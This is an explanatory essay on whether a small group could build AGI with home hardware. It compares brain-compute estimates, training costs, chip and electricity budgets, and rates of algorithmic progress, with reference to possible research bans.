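# Could a small group in a basement build AGI from scratch?

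## What would it mean to build AGI from scratch in a basement?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the range of intellectual work people can, including long projects, without human intervention. The companies that have come closest to it train their systems in very large data centers. Researchers disagree about whether AGI requires that scale or whether a few people could build it alone, with hardware they buy and house themselves. The disagreement matters for policy because a government can find a data center much more easily than a basement. It is hard to settle partly because people mean different things by "AGI" and "from scratch".

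People usually call the small-scale scenario "brain in a box in a basement". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used the phrase in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and said he had taken it from someone else. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he describes a programming team that finds some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and after a while in its basement builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. So even in this version, the team starts with the published work of a whole scientific community. Yudkowsky also said that his organization, the Singularity Institute, planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would release theirs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took up the phrase in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He guesses that one gaming graphics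 card would be enough to both train and run the system, once somebody finds the right algorithm.

Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, put the worry in a more general form. She had in mind a world where a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought this particularly likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
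- Software, rather than computing power, is what holds progress back.
- The computing power that individuals can get hold of grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more direct extension of existing methods than safe AGI is.
- Organizations can't keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because somebody is willing to go as far as extortion to get it.

She added a variant in which safe AGI does come first but can't protect anyone against the unsafe systems that follow.

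Bergal's evidence was an extrapolation from machine learning as it looked in March 2020. Large organizations made most of the progress, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Her post is short and tentative (she asked readers whether the scenario deserved to be taken seriously), and it contains no measurements. A team that reproduces a result also already knows that the result is possible, and usually knows roughly how the discoverers got it, so reproducing it with few resources is weak evidence about what the same team could do alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

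### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems in this argument are neural networks. A neural network does arithmetic on numbers that stand for pieces of text, passing them through layers of simple connected units to produce a prediction. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and everything the model has learned is stored in these weights. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's prediction with the right answer, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is using the trained model, for example to answer a question, while the weights stay fixed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

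Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published every stage of the work, which most companies don't. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that they first assembled 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including a large collection of academic papers. They then removed duplicates and chose a mix of about 6 trillion tokens to train on. The model's architecture, or network layout, is a transformer, as in nearly all current language models. Transformers use a mechanism called "attention" to pick out which earlier words matter for the next one. The larger version has 32 billion weights.

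The team then pretrained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, teaching it to predict the next token. This produces a "base model", which has absorbed a lot of information but doesn't yet follow instructions well. The team continued training on a smaller, higher-quality set of mathematics, code and questions with answers, and after that on long documents. The last stage was post-training. The model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it attempts problems whose answers a program or another model can grade, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

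Researchers measure all this arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (For chips the relevant figure is FLOP per second.) *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Olmo 3's predecessor, gives the standard approximation for pretraining:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × training tokens × number of weights

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations. For the larger Olmo 3, this gives 6 × 5.5 trillion × 32 billion, or about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so producing one token takes roughly 64 billion operations. A machine that can run a model comfortably may therefore be far too slow to train it.

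The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-center chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip per hour. Pretraining on one such chip at the same pace would have taken about 111 years. The $2.75 million covers applying a recipe the team had already worked out, but not the research that produced it, and the paper has more than 60 authors. The resulting model was close to the best freely downloadable ones of its size, but small beside a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

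### What would count as success

A small group trying to build AGI could have either of two goals, and people arguing about basement AGI often switch between them. One is to match today's frontier models, which in late 2026 means systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The other is to build a system that carries out long projects with no human help. Byrnes's demanding test for this is whether the system can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human intervention.

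Matching the frontier is the easier of the two goals to reason about. A frontier model already exists, its makers have published at least an outline of the method, and it has a price. There is no agreed example of a system that can carry out long projects, so any cost estimate is a guess about a machine that may work quite differently. A group could also achieve one goal without the other. A home-made copy of a frontier model would share any weaknesses the original still has, and if Byrnes is right, a small system of another kind could learn to run a company without first matching a frontier model.

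How far apart the two are at present is uncertain. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried something like a small version of Byrnes's test in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He told the model to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. It estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 percent. Mollick stopped it before launch because he worried that customers would get poor value for their money, so the trial did not test whether the model could run the business. He thought that a few hours of human work a week might fill the gap, and that if AGI means consistently running a business independently, "we are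 likely not there yet".

Others say AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said so outright, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. Astra's best-known result came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds that a system must explore without instructions. It scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Even a perfect score wouldn't do much to settle whether Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmark's own organizers say closed puzzles leave out the open-ended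 complexity of the real world.

Part of the disagreement is over what "AGI" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), found that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that the first large language models already qualified, since they were general, if barely articulate. Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI early on, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet and use vast computing power on simple queries. Bach's objection is the most relevant to a basement project, because a small group would need a system that learns well from much less reading on a much smaller machine, which current methods don't provide.

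### Five starting points

"From scratch" is a matter of degree. The list below orders starting points from the least help to the most, and each includes everything above it.

1. General science and chips that anyone can buy. The group has textbooks on mathematics, neuroscience and programming, and it has computers, but no AI papers and no AI software. It would have to invent the training of neural networks for itself. Even this is a long way from nothing, since the chips come out of an industry that no basement could replace.

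2. Published AI papers and free software. The group can read how transformers work and how other teams trained them, and it can download tools such as PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks. The training code for Olmo 3 belongs here. All this spares the group decades of other people's trial and error, though it still has to perform every operation of the training run itself.

3. Public training data. The team behind Olmo 3 released its 9 trillion cleaned tokens along with the mixes it actually used, so another group needn't crawl and clean the web. Some of this data also carries over the abilities of existing models. The post-training sets contain synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, which is to say text that other models wrote, and a group that trains on them is borrowing from finished models even if it never downloads one.

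4. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Now somebody else has paid for the pretraining, and the group can run the model and retrain it for its own purposes. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish these from "fully open" models such as their own, which come with data, code and intermediate versions as well. Access to a strong model also allows distillation, the training of a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. It also notes the limit: distillation needs a teacher, so it can't directly push past the best existing models.

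5. AI agents that do research. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a way to run code, plus software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for an original study in his field, and it picked a question, found the data and wrote the paper for less than an hour of his time. The paper ran to 182 pages, he judged it unpublishable as it stood, and nobody had fully checked the results. It was also a study of company registration fees, which says little about whether the same model could invent a better way to train AI. And Fable runs on other people's servers, so a group that leans on it is borrowing a data center it could never house. An agent built on downloaded weights would avoid that.

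Claims about building AGI from scratch conflict less than they seem to once we specify where the builders start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* figure of hundreds of millions of dollars is for a developer who has the papers and software and can gather the data, but must pay for the whole training run. Byrnes also uses "from scratch" to mean without anybody's existing weights, yet he expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022, because he is counting on a different algorithm that nobody has found. Yudkowsky's team had at least starting point 2 plus some insights of its own, and so did the small teams whose imitations impressed Bergal. None of these writers imagines a group at starting point 1.

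### Two questions about a ban

If governments prohibited further work on making AI more capable or cheaper to train, a small group might still build AGI in a basement if what is already public, plus the group's own work, were enough. Even if that isn't enough today, it might become enough if researchers elsewhere kept sharing their progress.

If published research is already enough for a small group to build AGI, a research ban would come too late, and prevention would depend on controlling hardware or watching people. A ban would help much more if today's research falls short but several more years of open publishing would make up the difference, because it would cut off the research that small groups depend on. If no amount of shared research would make it possible to build AGI in a basement, inspectors could concentrate on data centers, and the ban would need some other justification.

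Byrnes holds that the crucial algorithm is still missing and that progress toward it comes from researchers who play with toy models and post their papers and code online, so on his view continued sharing brings the danger closer. (He also thinks regulation of such work is too unlikely to be worth discussing.) Bergal's conditions also mostly concern what small groups keep getting from outside, and a research ban would affect only some of it. Personal computers, for example, could keep getting faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

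Public material accumulates and is hard to remove. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and a paper that thousands of people have copied is almost as hard to withdraw. So even if the public material is not yet enough, it could become enough as more comes out. A ban could at best stop the additions.

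## How much computing power fits in a basement, and how much would AGI need?

A group's training budget is the number of operations its chips can perform in the time it is willing to wait:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips never reach their advertised peak in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Forty percent of that peak is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. Olmo 3's pretraining reached about 30 percent, going by published figures, and an amateur could easily do worse.

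The best gaming card on sale is Nvidia's RTX 5090. Its peak is about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. (Shorter formats run faster and longer ones slower, so quoted peaks for the same card can differ several times over.) In a year at 40 percent of peak, one card performs:

2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

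A richer group could buy a server with eight H100s, the chip used to train Olmo 3. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second per watt. At its maximum draw of 700 watts, that is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Running for a year, again at 40 percent of maximum speed, eight H100s perform about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the same as 38 gaming cards.

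### Electricity, prices and chips

The gaming card draws about 575 watts, and a computer built around it runs from an ordinary wall socket. The server is harder to power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes. At that rate, eight chips and their supporting equipment need nearly 10 kilowatts, or as much as about nine homes. An electrician could still wire this up. Many American houses have a 200-amp supply at 240 volts, which can continuously deliver roughly 38 kilowatts, so a house might support three servers, perhaps four, if the household used little other electricity. All of this power turns into heat, and one server would warm the basement about as much as six or seven electric space heaters.

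The server costs much less to run than to buy. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range the research institute Epoch AI uses in its cost estimates, the server's electricity would cost $7,000 to $18,000 a year. Buying such a server has usually cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Renting eight H100s for a year would cost around $140,000, based on Epoch's assumed price of about $2 an hour for each.

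Gaming hardware has become much more expensive. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in early 2025, and by about September 2026 the cheapest one in the United States cost $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, which suppliers are diverting to AI data centers. Ordinary computer memory costs six times what it did a year earlier. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent in three months. Data-center chips may also become more expensive, since Kundu (2025), in *A $5,000 RTX 5090?*, relayed a report from unnamed industry insiders that their prices would rise too. A group could match the eight-chip server's rated computing power with 38 gaming cards for about $190,000, but the cards would draw more than 20 kilowatts and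 exchange data far more slowly than the server's chips.

Hardware gets cheaper over longer periods. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year, so a tenfold improvement takes nearly nine years. The jump in the RTX 5090's price cancelled about three and a half years of that progress. Flagship data-center chips have improved faster. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 50% a year, though companies buy these chips by the rack. Where the house's wiring is the limit, energy efficiency matters more than price, and Rahman finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years.

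Nobody can avoid having to buy advanced chips by making them at home. A leading-edge chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart think the supply chain is so narrow that governments could monitor it more reliably than they could find hidden data centers. Groups in different places could get more computing power by training one model across all their computers, at some loss of efficiency.

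### The gap to frontier training runs

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. One gaming card would need about 190,000 years to do this much arithmetic, and the eight-chip server about 5,000 years.

Epoch estimates that the run used 246 million H100 chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. These figures are rough because they rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch calls vague. They also imply that the chips ran at about 57 percent of their 16-bit peak, compared with 40 percent in the basement calculation. At 57 percent, the basement server would finish in 3,500 years instead of 5,000, so the uncertainty makes little difference to a small group.

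Older frontier models are also out of reach. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The server would need 210 years to do that much computation. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center of December 2025 could do over 20 runs of this size every month.

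There are no published estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. When a developer discloses a model's size and its amount of training data, or its hardware and how long training took, Epoch AI can calculate the total directly. When the developer discloses neither, Epoch sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. For models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use it for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores partly reflect extra computation during inference. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but we can't work out from a company's total how much went into any one model. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the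 gap in late 2026 is probably wider than the Grok 4 comparison suggests.

If training AGI takes even more computing power than xAI used for Grok 4, a basement group has no hope of doing it on present hardware. People who think a basement could be enough accept this arithmetic, but they think AGI could be trained with far less computing power than Grok 4. Their main evidence is the human brain.

### What the brain suggests

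A human brain uses about 20 watts and learns to do science within a few decades. If we knew how much computation goes on in it, we would have some idea of how much is enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made the most thorough attempt at this question. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods:

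- Count the signals that pass between brain cells, and estimate how many FLOP it takes to model each one (the "mechanistic" method).
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Start from the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so 20 watts can pay for only so much computation.
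- Use the rate at which parts of the brain communicate with each other as a clue. Carlsmith only sketched this method and did not vet its numbers.

He put the most trust in the method of counting signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, or connections between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 electrical pulses, or spikes, per second. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

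Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He thought it less than 10 percent likely that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. Among his many warnings were that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers. He also pointed out that FLOP often aren't what limits a brain model. For example, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation whose synapses would have taken up 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

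Taken at face value, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is the peak of a single H100. But this only covers running a brain-like system, and the group would have to train it first. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, drew on his work for a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and one of her estimates treats a human childhood as the training run. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so:

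10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The eight-chip server would finish this in about ten years, and the gaming card in about 380. A patient group could wait the ten years, and using three servers would cut the time to a little over three.

The lifetime figure is as uncertain as Carlsmith's range. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, it drops to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would take the server about five weeks. At 10<sup>17</sup>, it rises to 10<sup>26</sup>, which would take a thousand years. So we can't tell from the brain comparison alone whether AGI fits in a basement.

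Olmo 3's training took about as much computation as the central lifetime figure, and GPT-4's took about 20 times more. Neither model can do the range of work that a thirty-year-old can. If the lifetime figure is anywhere near right, AI developers have been able to afford enough computation for AGI for years but lack a better way of using it.

### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that Carlsmith was too cautious. He thinks 10<sup>14</sup> is a much better guess for the number of synapses than 10<sup>15</sup>, since the larger figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and after reading about how neurons in the cortex (the brain's outer layer) combine their inputs, he is comfortable with one FLOP per spike. He arrives at an upper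 limit of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, which roughly matches the 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> he quotes for the RTX 4090, the best gaming card at the time.

Byrnes regards even this limit as very generous, because it measures the computing power needed to imitate neurons, when an engineer would only need to run the algorithm that the neurons carry out. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. The Super Nintendo console of 1990, for example, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, though people in the 1990s had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines using less faithful imitations. Byrnes would cut the brain estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for this reason, but he admits that he offers no justification for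 the size of the factor.

Byrnes concluded in 2023 that a PC with one RTX 4090 had a 75 percent chance of being enough to run human-level AGI at human speed. He defines "human-level" as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that the algorithm has been widely known for three years, so that people have had time to make it efficient. The median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site, was much higher, at 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, even though the Metaculus question used a lower bar for AGI. Byrnes suspects that some forecasters had in mind an enormous language model that would pass the test by brute force.

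Using Byrnes's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s instead of 10<sup>15</sup> lowers the lifetime estimate for training to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The eight-chip server could do that much computation in one year, and the gaming card would need 38 years.

Byrnes argues that for anything that learns as people do, training takes little computing power relative to running. Raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the same ratio might be several hundred million for AI systems like today's. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference and attributes it mostly to different algorithms.

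A ratio of 20 isn't enough by itself to make training practical in a basement, though. A machine that could only just run an AGI at human speed would need 20 years to train one. To train on a single card in reasonable time, the algorithm has to run far faster than a brain does, and the argument that it can depends on the unexplained factor of 100. If that factor is right, a lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which one RTX 5090 can finish in under five months, but without it the card needs decades.

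In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes assumes training would be at least 100 times faster than human learning. He expects the speedup to come from faster chips, from many copies learning in parallel, and from leaving out the parts of a human upbringing that don't help with the work. In a footnote, he adds that training on one gaming card might still take many months, and that he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks instead. He also puts the requirement at a thousandth of what GPT-4 took, which comes to about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or eight years on a gaming card and two months on ten H100s. His claim is therefore weakest for a single card. A small server would be enough under any of his estimates, and a government looking for secret projects wouldn't find one much more easily than a single card.

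### Would it fit in memory?

A chip can only work on numbers it can store and fetch, so Byrnes also needed an estimate of how much a brain remembers. He took a roundabout route:

1. At least a tenth of the cortex seems to hold the sort of knowledge that a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts.
2. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds 100 times more of this knowledge than any person does. So a person's share is about 1 gigabyte.
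3. If a tenth of the cortex holds 1 gigabyte, the whole cortex holds about 10.

As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which struck him as rather a lot. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could go through everything that person knows 100 times a second. He thought this was very likely enough for thinking at human speed.

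In 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his view, but it does affect which hardware would be enough. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and the RTX 5090 has 32, so 100 gigabytes doesn't fit on either. Even if it did, the RTX 4090 could read through it only ten times a second. The server has more than enough memory, with 80 gigabytes on each of its eight chips. Byrnes argues that most memories are dormant at any moment, which is why people need reminding of things, so a well-designed program wouldn't have to read everything each time. This is plausible, but the algorithm is still unknown, so nobody knows whether it would work that way.

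Training probably needs more memory than the finished system does. Machine-learning researchers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes suggests this is because a learner has to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right, and can discard most of them at the end. He acknowledges that this turned a vague worry about memory speed into a specific one.

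The strongest objection came from a commenter on his post, who argued that graphics cards are poorly suited to running a brain model. In a brain, only a small share of the possible connections exist and most neurons are silent at any moment. A graphics card reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers, and in a brain model most of those numbers would be zero. By the commenter's figures, running the model this way takes about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second rather than 10<sup>14</sup>. A program that skipped the zeros would have to fetch a number from memory for nearly every operation, and doing that fast enough would take around 100 RTX 4090s. Another commenter estimated that the brain's connection strengths would fill 68 terabytes, which is over 100 times the server's memory.

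Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than a language model does. He estimates that GPT-3 processed and learned from a step of text with about a tenth of the operations that the language areas of the cortex perform in the time it takes to have a thought. He takes this as evidence that an AGI can get by with far fewer stored connections than a brain, without extra computation. The commenter estimated that the brain and GPT-3 use similar amounts of computation, and added that the brain learned from far less data, which may be what its extra connections are for. I don't think either of them could settle this without knowing the algorithm. If the commenter is right, the project would need something like a small company's server room instead of a gaming PC.

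### What a lifetime leaves out

The lifetime figure counts only the computation a brain does after birth. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a newborn brain's layout, drives and way of learning. Byrnes accepts that the brain has some built-in fine-tuning, but he thinks a small team of programmers could get it right by trial and error. If he is wrong, the builders would have to search for it by computer, which could take far more computing power than the lifetime figure.

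Cotra covered this possibility in her forecast by using several "anchors", or starting points for an estimate. One was the computation performed by evolution, which she put at around 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, far beyond any data center. Another started from the size of the human genome, and others from how much training present-day neural networks would need if they were as capable as a brain. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent and multiplied its estimate by an inefficiency factor centered on 1,000, which brings it to about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is twice the computation used to train Grok 4, and it would take the basement server 10,000 years.

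Byrnes answered her in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), where he argues from assumptions he doesn't fully endorse. The main ones are that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks and that somebody will eventually work it out.

Cotra's most direct argument was that if a lifetime's worth of computation were enough, some company would already have built AGI. In 2019, DeepMind used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and several companies could have paid for ten or a hundred times more. Byrnes replies that no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Companies have since used hundreds of times the lifetime figure without building a system that everyone accepts as AGI, which fits both views. That much computation clearly isn't enough with present methods,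 but this is little evidence about methods that don't exist yet.

She also noted that current models need far more data than a person ever sees. Someone who takes in 50,000 words a day for thirty years meets about 550 million words, and Olmo 3 trained on several thousand times as many. Byrnes expects an algorithm that learns as the brain does to need about as much data as a brain. Carl Shulman, another researcher, has an explanation for the gap that is less favorable to a small group. Under the rules that hold for language models, a network as large as the brain would do best with millions of years of experience, and humans learn from only a few decades because their lives are short. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation.

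The factor of 1,000 came partly from comparisons between human technology and nature. Human-made devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into operations on a chip, so his estimate already includes the inefficiency of chips. The objection seems right about hardware, but it doesn't address the chance that human programmers will come up with a worse learning method than the brain's, which would also justify a large factor.

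He would set the factor well below 1, for the same reason that a calculator program needs less computing power than a simulation of a physical calculator. One line of code that computes a sine wave can replace a ring of 30 neurons that passes a wave of activity round and round. This example shows that savings are possible, but not how large they are, since other brain circuits may not be so simple.

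The table puts these estimates beside the basement budget.

| Training run | Total FLOP | One RTX 5090 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain estimate, with his factor of 100 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 5 months | 4 days |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8 years | 10 weeks |
| Byrnes's brain estimate, without the factor | 10<sup>23</sup> | 38 years | 1 year |
| Lifetime figure from Carlsmith's estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 380 years | 10 years |
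| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8,000 years | 210 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 190,000 years | 5,000 years |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10<sup>27</sup> | 380,000 years | 10,000 years |

The brain-based estimates alone differ by a factor of a million, mostly because researchers disagree about how good the algorithm will be. Whether a few people could find a good enough algorithm is a separate question from whether they could afford to run it.

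### Early versions are rarely efficient

A long comment on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the first AGI might still need a data center, even if a gaming card is eventually enough. Before anyone has the complete new method, people will have weaker and more wasteful versions of it. A version that needs 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime would be useless in a basement, but a company with a large cluster could run it and get value from it. So the commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

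In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that AGI won't necessarily be built first on a big cluster. He notes that people do far more tinkering on small machines than on giant ones, and that a startup or university group that found a much better algorithm might push it to human level with whatever hardware it had. He also expects researchers to make the method efficient early, since nobody wants to wait a year for a result when a few months of programming could shorten the wait.

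That may well be how a university group would behave, but his own estimates are less encouraging for an isolated one. In his "lifetime anchor" post, he looks at how long neural networks took to go from a promising method to an industrial one. He counts seven years, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years, because much of the existing software, hardware and expertise would carry over. Both figures are for a whole field at work. His 75 percent for the gaming PC likewise assumes three years of widespread effort, and he notes that the wait would be longer if the method were secret and only a few people were working on it.

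The group would also need computing power for its experiments. Byrnes expects one or two full-length training runs to be enough, along with a great many smaller studies to get the settings right. He cites GPT-3 as a model that needed only one full run. OpenAI could do its smaller studies on other machines, but a group with a single server has to choose between running experiments and training the model. If the full run takes a year, a mistake in the settings could waste that year.

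## Does shared research lower the computing power needed for small builders too?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation, and many publish their methods, so a small group doesn't have to make every discovery itself. If those savings apply to small training runs as much as to large ones, the group gets closer to any fixed level of ability every year, even without buying more chips.

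Researchers express such a saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method needs to match the new one. Suppose the old method needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a gain of 4. For a group with one RTX 5090, the new method cuts the training run from nearly four years to just under one.

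A method can also save more on large runs than on small ones, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. If a method cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and by a factor of 10 at 10<sup>24</sup>, the developers with the biggest budgets would benefit most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats this factor as a function of compute, f(C), so the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method's results with C. Most other estimates give one number for runs of every size.

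### How fast the requirement has fallen

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a factor of 3 a year, and about 22,000 over the whole period. In an older study, Hernandez and Brown found slower progress in image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a factor of about 1.7 a year.

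Developers of the language models in Ho's data tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this might cut the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

Epoch AI, where Ho works, has become less sure of the figure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and much of the measured progress may come from better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes. The central estimate is still a factor of 3 a year, but Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, quote a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64. Over five years, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 8 at the low end of that range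 and about a billion at the high end.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated a narrower kind of progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reach an already achieved level of ability falls. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.) He combined Epoch's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which pools many tests. For each score, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through those models over time. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year using a weighted average of the slopes, or 16 using the median. Unlike Ho's figure, these estimates include improvements in post-training.

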